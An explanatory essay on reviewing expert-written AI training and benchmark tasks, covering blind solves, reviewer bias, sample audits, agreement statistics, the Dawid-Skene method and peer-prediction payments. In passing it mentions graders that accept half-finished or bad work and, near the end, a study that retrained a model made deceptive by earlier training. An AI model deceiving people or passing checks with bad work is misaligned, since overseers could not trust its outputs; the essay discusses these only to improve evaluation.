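Training authors is cheap per task only if they stay long enough to write many tasks. If NBME's workshop takes 16 hours, the same course would cost a vendor $1,600 per author at $100 an hour. That is $32 per question for a USMLE author, who writes 50 questions in a year, but it would be about $850 per task at the APEX-Agents average of under two tasks per expert. This is another reason for vendors with many occasional authors to rely on trained editors.

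## Which layers of review catch which flaws?

An expert who attempts a task before seeing the answer can catch wrong answer keys and unclear prompts that someone who only reads the finished task will often miss. Adding more readers helps little if they all overlook the same flaws. Most of the review procedures below come from benchmarks, with a few from training. The experiments on how reviewers behave come from medicine, forensic science and online work.

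| Layer | Catches best | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Author's written solution | Slips in the derivation | Assumptions the author makes without noticing |
| Automatic checks | Missing files, broken software, badly formed criteria | Wrong keys and missing criteria |
| Blind solve | Wrong keys, incomplete prompts | Shared misconceptions, graders that accept bad work |
| Peer review with the answer visible | False or vague criteria, unrealistic tasks | Plausible wrong keys, facts missing from the prompt |
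| Adjudication | Errors that reviewers disagree about | Errors that nobody raised |
| Sample audit | A high flaw rate in the whole batch | Individual flaws outside the sample |
| Reports after release | Flaws that make good answers fail | Flaws that make bad answers pass |

### The author's written solution

Question writers catch some of their own mistakes when they have to explain the answer. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, mostly at a three-day workshop in May 2026. Each contributor entered a question and its answer, and could continue only if at most three of five AI models got it right. The contributor then had to write a full solution, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw. The organizers required it only to make contributors think through the derivation. In several cases, contributors found a mistake in their original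 construction while writing the solution and corrected the answer.

A written solution also lets a reviewer check the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 AI-written solutions and found a genuine error in the reasoning of 24 of the 154 that reached the correct answer. Experts may reach correct answers through faulty reasoning less often than models do, but a reviewer who compares only final answers would never catch those cases.

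Writing things out helps least with unstated assumptions. The California lawyer who forgot to name the state in the non-compete task could write a flawless account of California law without noticing the omission.

### Automatic checks and trial runs

Software is good at detecting missing or malformed material. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, models screened every draft for missing files, tasks that didn't belong to the occupation and requests that looked too simple. The task writers treated these flags as suggestions and remained responsible for their tasks.

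*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) similarly used a model to flag rubric criteria that were ambiguous or tested two things at once. An expert then decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each one. A second reviewer ran the check again, and most rubrics needed two or three rounds. Because the check goes line by line, it can't find missing criteria.

Other faults appear only when someone runs the task. Auriel W, writing about training environments, gives the example of a simulated sales system that returns customer data several minutes old. The agent makes reasonable decisions from the old data, gets low scores for them and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Some environments carry changes over from one attempt to the next, or make a timed-out request seem to have worked by returning a default value. Auriel's rule is to fix the environment first if its failure rate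 is above 5%.

Graders can also fail in ways that no reader of the task would notice. OpenAI's experimental automatic grader for GDPval couldn't reliably mark 12 of the 220 published tasks, although experts had reviewed each of them at least three times. The reasons included that the grader had no internet access and could run only Python.

### Solving the task blind

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, required a form of blind solve for most tasks that outsiders submitted to its bounty program. These tasks were for evaluation, not training. According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, the tester should be fairly skilled in the field but can't have written the task or know anything about its solution beyond what is in the prompt. The tester gets the same files, software and restrictions as an AI agent. They time themselves, record their progress about every half hour,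 save versions of any code and answer a list of questions about the task afterward.

METR lists missing files and loopholes as typical faults in the first version of a task. A tester will find a missing file, but one who does the task honestly may never learn that half-finished work would have passed. METR's rules for tasks that already have evidence of being fair, such as old homework assignments, are better at catching loopholes. Writers of these tasks can skip the full run, but they should submit an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one they have, and confirm that each gets the expected score. These checks would be worth doing for every task.

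Two of METR's rules weaken the blind solve. The author finds the tester, and the two can split the bounty however they like, so both have a reason to want the task to pass. Testers may also use AI tools as long as they say which ones. That saves time, but a model may fill in a missing convention without the tester noticing that the prompt left it out. METR has since paused the program, and its guide gives no figures for how many flaws testers found.

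An open-ended task has no single correct answer to compare against, so the grader has to score the tester's work. If an experienced lawyer writes a good memo without seeing the rubric and it scores 40%, someone should check whether the prompt called for what the failed criteria require.

### Why reviewers accept an answer they can see

Suppose a second employment lawyer reviews the non-compete task with the answer key open. The reviewer reads in the key that the clause is void in California, remembers the rule and agrees. The prompt left out the state, but the reviewer got it from the key. If they had to answer before seeing the key, they would probably ask which state the engineer works in.

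The closest evidence comes from firearms examiners, who review one another's conclusions about whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of real casework, found that reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of conclusions when they worked blind and 12.5% when they could see the first examiner's conclusion. If the blind figure is how often a second expert would reach a different view, non-blind reviewers raised only about three in ten of their disagreements. These disagreements concerned the strength of the evidence, so not all of them were errors. But Scientific American describes a clear error in Rhode Island, where examiners matched two cartridge cases despite differences that should have ruled out a single gun. Non-blind verification made the problem worse, and it took an outside expert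 to find the mistake.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to establish its credibility. It was then wrong on 12 of the other 40. That error rate is high for a medical product but within the range that auditors have found in expert-written benchmarks.

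With a real AI tool, the effect was much smaller. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Those who saw the tool's output from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who recorded their own diagnosis first accepted 65%. For findings that needed immediate care, the rates were 67% and 65%. When the tool was wrong about a finding on which experts usually agree, the radiologists who had seen its output first were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

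Reviewers can explain an approval without having formed their own view. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified the choice. On four trials per worker, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and the justifications they wrote were as long as genuine ones and took as much time. Subject experts would presumably notice more often, but a fluent comment under an approved task is weak evidence of a careful review.

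A simple remedy is for the review software to hide the answer until reviewers have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) hid a model's suggested labels this way. This doesn't have to take longer, since Fogliato's two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But reviewers can stick to their own first answer. The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output changed it in only about 5% of the cases where the tool disagreed, even though the tool was more accurate than they were overall.

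### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 60% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 40% × 40% = 16% of flaws get past both. Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because they share the author's training. To catch 60% overall, each must catch 86% of the visible flaws. Together they miss only 2% of the visible flaws but all of the invisible ones, so 31% get through. With *n* reviewers who each catch a share *c*, and a share *s* of flaws that none of them can see, the share that gets through is

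$$s + (1-s)\left(1 - \frac{c}{1-s}\right)^n$$

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if misses are unrelated | Flaws missed if 30% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |

A vendor that knows only how many flaws a single reviewer catches can't tell which column applies.

GDPval looks more like the right-hand column. After the automatic screening, a generalist checked each of its 1,320 tasks against the project's rules. An expert in the occupation then judged whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided, and a third reviewer worked with the author until the task met the standard. The average task had five human reviews. When other experts rated the prompts while grading work on these tasks, they judged 8.4% underspecified and another 2.3% overspecified. If five reviewers had each independently caught 60% of underspecified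 prompts, only 1% of prompts would still have been underspecified, even if every first draft had been.

Underspecified tasks could also have passed review without shared blind spots. If half the first drafts were underspecified and each review independently caught 30% of those that remained, 8.4% of all tasks would still be underspecified at the end. The graders may also have applied a stricter standard than the reviewers. The occupational reviewers only had to judge whether someone could do the task, which is a less reliable check than doing it.

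### Adjudication

Blind review produces more disagreements to settle. At the rates in the firearms study, 1,000 tasks would lead to 423 disputes instead of 125. In the same study, the odds of an examiner's conclusion becoming the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners. They may have been right more often, but an adjudicator who doesn't know who held which view can't defer to status. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* hid the source of each judgment from the adjudicators when combining the judgments of physicists with those of debating language models.

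Merging rubrics is harder than choosing between two answers. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently write each rubric for RubricBench, then had a senior reviewer combine the versions and keep only the criteria with consensus. This removes one person's odd demands, but also anything important that only one person thought of. If two experts each independently write down 60% of the criteria a rubric needs, together they cover 84% but share only 36%. Omissions seem to be the most common flaw in expert rubrics, so the reviewer should probably keep a criterion that only one person wrote whenever the prompt calls for it. *LexRubric* (2026) allows this, because several lawyers draft rubrics independently and experts then review and consolidate the drafts.

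*Xpertbench* (2026) uses a cheaper process in which a language model drafts the rubric, an expert develops it, and at least one more expert checks each criterion for accuracy, clarity and weight. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria by the time the last expert sees them, so gaps are easy to miss.

### Auditing a sample of the batch

A sample audit tests how well the earlier layers worked. If a vendor delivers a large batch in which 10% of the tasks are flawed, and the developer examines 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

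| True flaw rate | Chance of finding no flaws in 20 tasks | Chance of finding no flaws in 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 30% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1% | Almost none |

If a developer finds no flaws in 60 tasks, it can conclude only that the flaw rate is below about 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need to check about 300 tasks and find no flaws. These numbers barely depend on the size of the batch, so audits of large orders are cheap relative to the price of the order. Blind-solving 60 contract tasks, at three hours each and $100 an hour, costs $18,000, which is less than 1% of the price of 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

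The table assumes that auditors never miss a flaw. If they catch only 60% of flawed tasks, a batch with 10% flawed tasks looks like one with 6%, and a 20-task audit finds no flaws 29% of the time. A clean sample of 60 then supports only the claim that fewer than about 8% of the batch's tasks are flawed.

Projects often tolerate some errors in a sample. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated video, researchers inspected 20% of each batch of human judgments. If more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong, a different person redid the whole batch. A batch of 100 would therefore fail if at least three of the 20 inspected judgments were wrong. A batch with 10 wrong judgments would pass 68% of the time, and one with 20 wrong would pass 18% of the time. Using a different person makes sense because the first would probably repeat any misunderstanding. But redoing a batch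 of expert-written tasks would cost far more, so a vendor is more likely to send the batch back through review.

### Flaws found after release

The Leipzig mathematicians kept looking for errors after they had collected the questions. All contributors could read every question along with the models' solutions, and their discussions led to some major corrections. A language model then reviewed each submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. As a result, authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three were dropped. During later test runs, authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Finally, authors reviewed their questions once more if no model had solved them.

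So four answers were still wrong after written solutions, discussion among colleagues and an AI review. Few wrong keys probably remain, since at least one newer model matched the key on 96 of the 100 questions in September 2026. Some of that agreement is circular, because authors had changed a few keys to match a model's answer. Models can also make the same mistake as an author.

FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, shows how long errors can last without such checks. It appeared in 2024. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which built and runs it, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* recounts that a month later Epoch AI had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total.

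Errors in public training data can also go uncorrected for a long time. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used training set. Someone found the bug months after release by inspecting the data by hand. Fixing it changed which response counted as better in nearly half of the examples.

For private training tasks, a developer's expert disagreeing with a score serves the same purpose as a bug report. *APTER* (2026), a training system based on rubrics, has experts decide whether the problem is a bad response from the model, a mistake by the judging model, a flaw in the rubric for that prompt, or a flaw in the general criteria behind the rubric. This is useful because each problem needs a different repair. But the general criteria stay fixed during a training run, so a flaw in them can keep distorting rewards until the run ends.

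### When reviewers can't keep up

Blind-solving every task quickly becomes impractical. If a developer bought 50,000 tasks in a month, which Foody considers possible for some leading developers, solving each one once, at three hours per task, would take 150,000 hours. That would require about 1,000 full-time reviewers across the right specialties.

Under that pressure, a review can become a formality. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses at a children's hospital where policy required a second nurse to check many drug doses. Nurses carried out more than 93% of the 3,563 required checks, but only 36 (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among doses that required a double check, those that received one did not have significantly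 fewer errors, although the margin of uncertainty includes a modest benefit. Independent checks were too rare to tell whether they worked better. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

Lack of time was only part of the reason. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found through interviews and observations that nurses on children's wards also considered many checks unnecessary. One said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A reviewer who has approved 30 tasks in a row by the same trusted author could easily feel the same way. The vendor's records would still show a review of every task, just as the hospital's would have shown high compliance.

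Recruiting reviewers from among the task writers can also create shared blind spots. OpenAI's researchers began GDPval by reviewing every task themselves. They promoted writers who consistently produced good tasks to reviewer, and the best reviewers then trained and promoted others. This is a practical way to find people who know both the occupation and the task format. The researchers also kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved. But if the training guide omits the rule that prompts should include a date, writers will leave dates out, and reviewers trained on the same guide won't object, however many are hired from that pool.

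### Where an extra hour helps most

An extra hour per task is usually better spent having someone new attempt the task than having another person read it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are flawed, and two reviewers with the shared blind spots described above have checked them all. About 63 flawed tasks remain, 60 of which have flaws that neither reviewer could see. A third reviewer with the same training would find two or three more. Someone from a neighboring specialty who could see a tenth of the 60 would find six, and someone who could see half would find 30.

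In an hour, a tester can solve several short physics questions completely. For a contract task that takes three hours, METR's "expedited" check is a good alternative to solving it in full. The tester reads the instructions, explores the files, notes anything confusing or missing, and describes how they would approach the problem. Comparing that approach with the rubric should reveal hidden requirements and missing criteria. If time remains, the tester can try to satisfy the rubric with a short, bad answer, which tests for flaws that honest attempts don't expose.

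If a vendor doesn't have an hour to review every task, it should concentrate on the riskiest ones. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, found that double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation was more effective at detecting errors than checking every drug. The survey can't show that the narrower focus caused the difference, but it's plausible that people check more carefully when they have fewer checks to do. High-risk training tasks would include those where no model ever matches the key, those the author reworked after models had solved them, and the first few by any new author. The vendor should still review some randomly chosen tasks, because otherwise it won't discover risks missing from its list.

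## How can author and reviewer reliability be estimated without known answers?

A vendor can estimate how often its reviewers are wrong by planting some tasks with known flaws, or by comparing several reviewers' verdicts on the same tasks. The comparison needs no known answers, but it works only if reviewers make different mistakes. If most of them share a blind spot or use the same AI assistant, they will appear accurate and the one reviewer who disagrees will appear unreliable. Most of the evidence below comes from crowd workers and AI models that label data, and very little comes from experts who write or review training tasks.

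### Planted tasks

The most direct test is to add to a reviewer's queue some tasks that the vendor already knows are flawed and some it knows are sound. The flawed tasks could include original versions of tasks that an audit later corrected. The sound tasks are there because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted flaws, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. With 100 planted flaws and the same catch rate, the range narrows to 60–78%. At three hours per contract task and $100 an hour, 100 planted tasks would cost $30,000 per reviewer, so for long tasks a vendor will have to accept the wider range.

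Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend planting from a few tens to a hundred items that look like the rest of the work and have answers nobody would dispute. They tested the effect of disguise on 90 online workers who were choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Some planted items were ordinary pairs with a clear winner, while others contained an obvious instruction such as "Please select the first option". Workers who passed the disguised items were more accurate on the other questions than workers who failed them, and this gap was smaller for the obvious items.

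Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that extra planted items help less than one would expect from ordinary statistics, because a more precise test lets workers cut their effort closer to the minimum that earns the bonus.

Planted tasks test reviewers only on the kinds of flaws that someone has already found. A reviewer who catches every planted arithmetic error may still not notice that a prompt doesn't name the state whose law applies.

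### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Without known answers, a vendor can have two reviewers judge the same tasks independently and count how often they agree. Suppose they judge 100 tasks, with these results.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: sound** | 77 | 9 | 86 |
| **First reviewer: flawed** | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

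They agree on 82 tasks, but they would agree on most of those by chance. Each reviewer calls 86% of the tasks sound, and two people giving random verdicts in that proportion would agree 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the reviewers achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} = 0.25$$

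Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A common standard for strong agreement is 0.60, so a kappa of 0.25 looks poor.

Yet these are the counts to expect from two good reviewers, each independently right 90% of the time, if five of the 100 tasks are flawed. If half the tasks were flawed, the same reviewers would still agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.64. A vendor therefore can't use kappa to compare teams that work on batches of different quality. With only 100 tasks, the kappa from this table also has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way.

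Kappa is still useful for showing when a high percentage of agreement is misleading. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI models agreed on most answers in one category because they labeled nearly everything "false". Their kappa was low because they disagreed about which few answers to label "true". A vendor whose reviewers approve almost everything would see the same pattern.

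Some researchers report an adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a sample of 25 records of AI agents' work. The paper reports 92.6% agreement and an adjusted kappa of 0.853. For judgments with two options, the adjusted kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate.

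### Why agreement isn't accuracy

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue that high agreement isn't sufficient for good labels, because two people who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions have a kappa of 1. High agreement isn't necessary either, as the two good reviewers with a kappa of 0.25 show.

Answers from a single source are especially likely to agree. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that repeated runs of one language model agreed very closely, even with settings meant to vary its output. This agreement shows that the model is consistent but doesn't establish that its answers are correct.

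Discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), three security experts scored AI explanations of attacks on websites. Their agreement on one measure was only 0.22 to 0.41 in the first blind round, but rose to 0.93 to 0.97 after they worked through shared reference examples. The paper sensibly treats the higher values as a sign that the experts had converged, and relies instead on a fourth expert who independently rechecked all 200 items.

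### Estimating truth and error rates together

Agreement also doesn't show which of two reviewers is better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record it differently.

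The method gives each person an error table. For a reviewer, the table contains the chance of calling a sound task sound and the chance of calling a flawed task flawed. (The chances of the wrong verdicts follow from these.) If the tables were known, the probability that a particular task is sound would be

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{\pi \prod_j s_j}{\pi \prod_j s_j + (1-\pi) \prod_j t_j}$$

Here *π* is the share of tasks that are sound. For each reviewer *j*, *s* is the chance that they would give their verdict to a sound task, and *t* is the chance that they would give it to a flawed one.

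Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time calls a task sound, and two reviewers who are right 60% of the time call it flawed. If the task is sound, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is flawed, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If sound and flawed tasks are equally common, the probability that this task is sound is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though two of the three reviewers called it flawed.

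In practice, the vendor knows neither the tables nor which tasks are sound. The method starts with a guess, usually the majority verdict on each task, and alternates between two calculations:

- It compares each reviewer's verdicts with the current estimates and fills in the error tables.
- It uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each task is sound.

The task above would count as 0.8 of a sound task and 0.2 of a flawed one, so the careful reviewer would get credit for 0.8 of a correct verdict and the other two would get 0.2 each. The calculations repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though it is quick on a modern computer.

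An error table contains more information than a single accuracy score. A reviewer who rejects half of all sound tasks makes many mistakes, but if they never approve a flawed task, their approval shows that the task is sound. A reviewer who approves 90% of sound tasks and 90% of flawed ones gets no weight, because their verdicts don't help distinguish the two.

This method needs at least three reviewers. The two-by-two table of two reviewers' verdicts gives only three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five, the flaw rate and two error rates for each reviewer. With three reviewers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Even then, the data would fit equally well if every verdict meant its opposite, so the method has to assume that most reviewers do better than chance.

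Known answers can make up for having too few reviewers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two AI models to classify code comments, and started the calculation from 400 human-labeled examples.

### How well does the method work?

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word meanings. They asked 228 online workers to choose dictionary senses for 45 words in context, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the resulting labels had an estimated probability above 99%. Trained students had agreed poorly on 20 of the 45 words, and their labels cost $0.70 per sentence, compared with $0.33 for the crowd's. But those probabilities are the method's own estimates and weren't independently checked against true answers, and no vendor can afford 25 expert reviews of a task.

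Simulations can test how well these methods work with fewer reviews, because the researcher knows the true answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of 12 people, with three labeling each item. With five experts and seven mediocre workers, majority voting was right 85.4% of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 88.7%. In another simulation, people's error rates depended on the true answer and two workers were deliberately unreliable. Majority voting was then right 79.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. Error rates in task review probably also depend on the true answer, since reviewers seem to miss flawed tasks more often than they reject sound ones.

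Estimates of individual skill are less reliable when there are only two possible verdicts. *REALM* (2026), which uses a related method while training a language model, always ranked simulated workers correctly. The best worker's true score was 0.9, which it estimated at between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with more than two options, but at 0.28 on a dataset with two. Reviewers who judge tasks "sound" or "flawed" also have two options, so a vendor should trust the ranking of its reviewers more than their estimated scores.

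### Hard tasks and small samples

A reviewer who gets the hardest tasks will look careless beside a colleague who gets the easy ones. One successor to the Dawid-Skene method, called GLAD, estimates an ability *a* for each person and an easiness *b* for each task. The chance of a correct verdict is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-ab}}$$

A strong reviewer with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on an easy task (*b* = 1.5) but only 65% of the time on a hard one (*b* = 0.3). A weaker reviewer with an ability of 1 would be right 82% of the time on the easy task. If the vendor gave the hard tasks to the strong reviewer and the easy ones to the weaker reviewer, a simple count would rank the weaker reviewer higher.

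*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD assumes people make false positives and false negatives equally often, while Dawid-Skene lets the two rates differ but ignores task difficulty. Neither can compare reviewers whose work never overlaps. If only cardiologists review the cardiology tasks, a high disagreement rate could mean that the tasks are hard or that the cardiologists are poor reviewers. To tell which, a vendor would need a few people who review in more than one field.

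Most experts also handle too few tasks to be scored reliably. If 1,000 authors all have a true flaw rate of 10% and the vendor audits ten tasks by each, about 70 will have three or more flawed tasks by chance, and dismissing them would not lower the flaw rate among those who remain.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's score toward the average until there is enough evidence to move it away. One way to do this is to give every author an imaginary history, such as 2 flaws in 20 tasks. An author with 3 flaws in 10 audited tasks then gets a score of

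$$\frac{2 + 3}{20 + 10} \approx 17\%$$

rather than 30%.

| Audited tasks | Flaws found | Raw rate | Rate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 27% |

The size of the imaginary history should depend on how much authors' true flaw rates vary. Two flaws in 20 is appropriate if those rates average 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. On that assumption, the author rated at 17% still has about a one-in-six chance of being no worse than average. That seems to justify auditing more of the author's tasks, but not dismissing the author.

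An imaginary history of judgments can also build in the conclusion that a reviewer is accurate. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how AI models recognize sounds and images, corrected its labels by using the Dawid-Skene method to combine votes from crowd workers and in-house experts. The in-house experts had no track record, so the researchers gave them the equivalent of 50 imaginary judgments that favored correct answers. This may well have been reasonable, but it makes the resulting scores weak evidence that the experts were accurate. A vendor that did the same for its senior reviewers would be slow to notice an inaccurate one.

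### Authors are harder to rate than reviewers

The Dawid-Skene method compares people who judged the same item, but each author writes different tasks, so a vendor can estimate an author's flaw rate only from what reviewers and auditors find. If a lenient reviewer catches 30% of flaws, a strict one catches 80%, and neither rejects sound tasks, an author with a true flaw rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 3% with the lenient reviewer and 8% with the strict one. Assigning reviewers at random averages out these differences.

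The model-failure requirement distorts the comparison further. Suppose two authors are equally careful, and each has wrong answer keys in 5% of their drafts. As in the earlier table, 9% of one author's accepted tasks and 34% of the other's could have wrong keys, because models solve more of the second author's sound drafts. Comparing drafts from before the model stage would be fairer.

When a task is short enough to solve several times, the vendor can have two or more other experts answer it blind. The vendor can then apply the Dawid-Skene method to all the answers, treating the author's key as one of them.

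For rubrics, the vendor can treat each criterion as an item. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts independently judged 272 model-written criteria without knowing which of two methods had produced each one. The paper reports each expert's pass rates separately, and both experts rated criteria that drew on several models as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. This is more convincing than a combined score because the finding doesn't depend on which expert is right.

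### Paying reviewers for informative reports

Reliability scores assume that people report what they think, but people may not do so if their pay depends on matching a colleague. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two people earn points by describing a picture in the same words. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a subtle flaw has a reason not to report it, because a colleague will probably miss it.

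Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, tries to fix this. It pays for a report according to how much it improves a prediction of what a colleague will report. One version uses the score

$$\log P(\text{colleague's report} \mid \text{my report}) - \log P(\text{colleague's report})$$

Suppose that 10% of tasks are flawed, and that each reviewer catches 60% of flawed tasks and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. A reviewer who thinks a task is flawed should still expect a colleague to pass it 64% of the time, so paying reviewers to agree would reward them for not reporting flaws. Peer prediction would pay these amounts, in points.

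| Reviewer's report | Colleague reports a flaw | Colleague reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | +1.24 | −0.34 |
| No flaw | −0.34 | +0.03 |

Flaw reports are rare, so two matching reports score highly. A reviewer who has seen a flaw can expect +0.24 points for reporting it and −0.10 for not reporting it. A reviewer who hasn't seen a flaw has a higher expected score for passing the task, so honest reporting is the better choice in both cases.

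Honest reviewing earns a higher score only if the colleague is honest too. If both reviewers pass everything without looking, each earns 0.03 points per task, slightly more than honest reviewers average. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the original method, along with its dependence on a real connection between what the two reviewers see.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted are rewarded. Suppose 30% of experts think an answer key is wrong, but the group's average prediction was only 10%. With a logarithmic score, those who objected earn log(0.30/0.10) = +1.10 and the others earn log(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. Everyone also earns points for accurate predictions. A minority can therefore be rewarded for what it knows,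 which is impossible when people are paid for agreeing. But the theory assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that the group is large, whereas most tasks have only two or three reviewers.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms, found the experimental evidence that they improve accuracy "sparse and generally weak", and didn't recommend using them yet. Many are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

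Lehmann describes one of the better results, an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online participants. People paid for predicting a skilled group's forecasts forecast about as accurately as people paid for matching real outcomes, and both did better than people with no accuracy bonus. But the participants probably believed that the skilled group was close to the truth, so the setup is more like a senior expert checking the work than two equals predicting each other.

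Peer prediction has had more encouraging results with AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer-prediction scores to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that calculated the scores was about 60 times smaller. In their version, honesty is also the highest-scoring stable strategy if everyone shares the same starting beliefs. They call that assumption unrealistic, but prove that the result approximately holds without it when the group is large and varied. Software can apply a complicated payment rule thousands of times, whereas an expert reviewer may not understand it.

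A vendor has a simpler option, because expert tasks can be verified, though at some expense. It can have a senior expert solve a random 5% of tasks and pay reviewers $200 for each correct verdict on those. If reviewers don't know which tasks are in the sample, a correct verdict on any task earns them an average of $10, and they gain nothing by guessing what a colleague will say.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

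The Dawid-Skene method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this essentially requires that errors come from slips or inattention rather than from the content. The method should therefore work fairly well for arithmetic mistakes, but it will work badly for unstated assumptions, because reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same ones.

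Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time, and two others, who copy their verdicts from the same AI assistant, are right 60% of the time. The two always agree, so they are always the majority. Starting from majority verdicts, the method rates both as 100% accurate. The first reviewer agrees with them on only 58% of tasks, so the method rates that reviewer as 58% accurate.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
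|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 58% |
| Each reviewer who copies the assistant | 60% | 100% |

More repetition won't correct this, because the wrong tables fit the data perfectly. The careful reviewer disagrees with the pair on 42 out of every 100 tasks and is right about 36 of them. If the vendor uses the scores to set pay or dismiss people, it will lose its best reviewer or teach that reviewer to go along with the others. Peer prediction would make matters worse if it scored the pair against each other, since each one's report perfectly predicts the other's.

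Agreement can't reveal how many errors people share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two readers of false claims, with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both wrongly accept the same 0.5% of the claims. If the less accurate reader also makes every error the better reader makes, both wrongly accept the same 5%, even though each reader's accuracy is unchanged.

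AI models share many of their errors, so three AI judges provide less evidence than three independent judges would. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong about a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26–27%.

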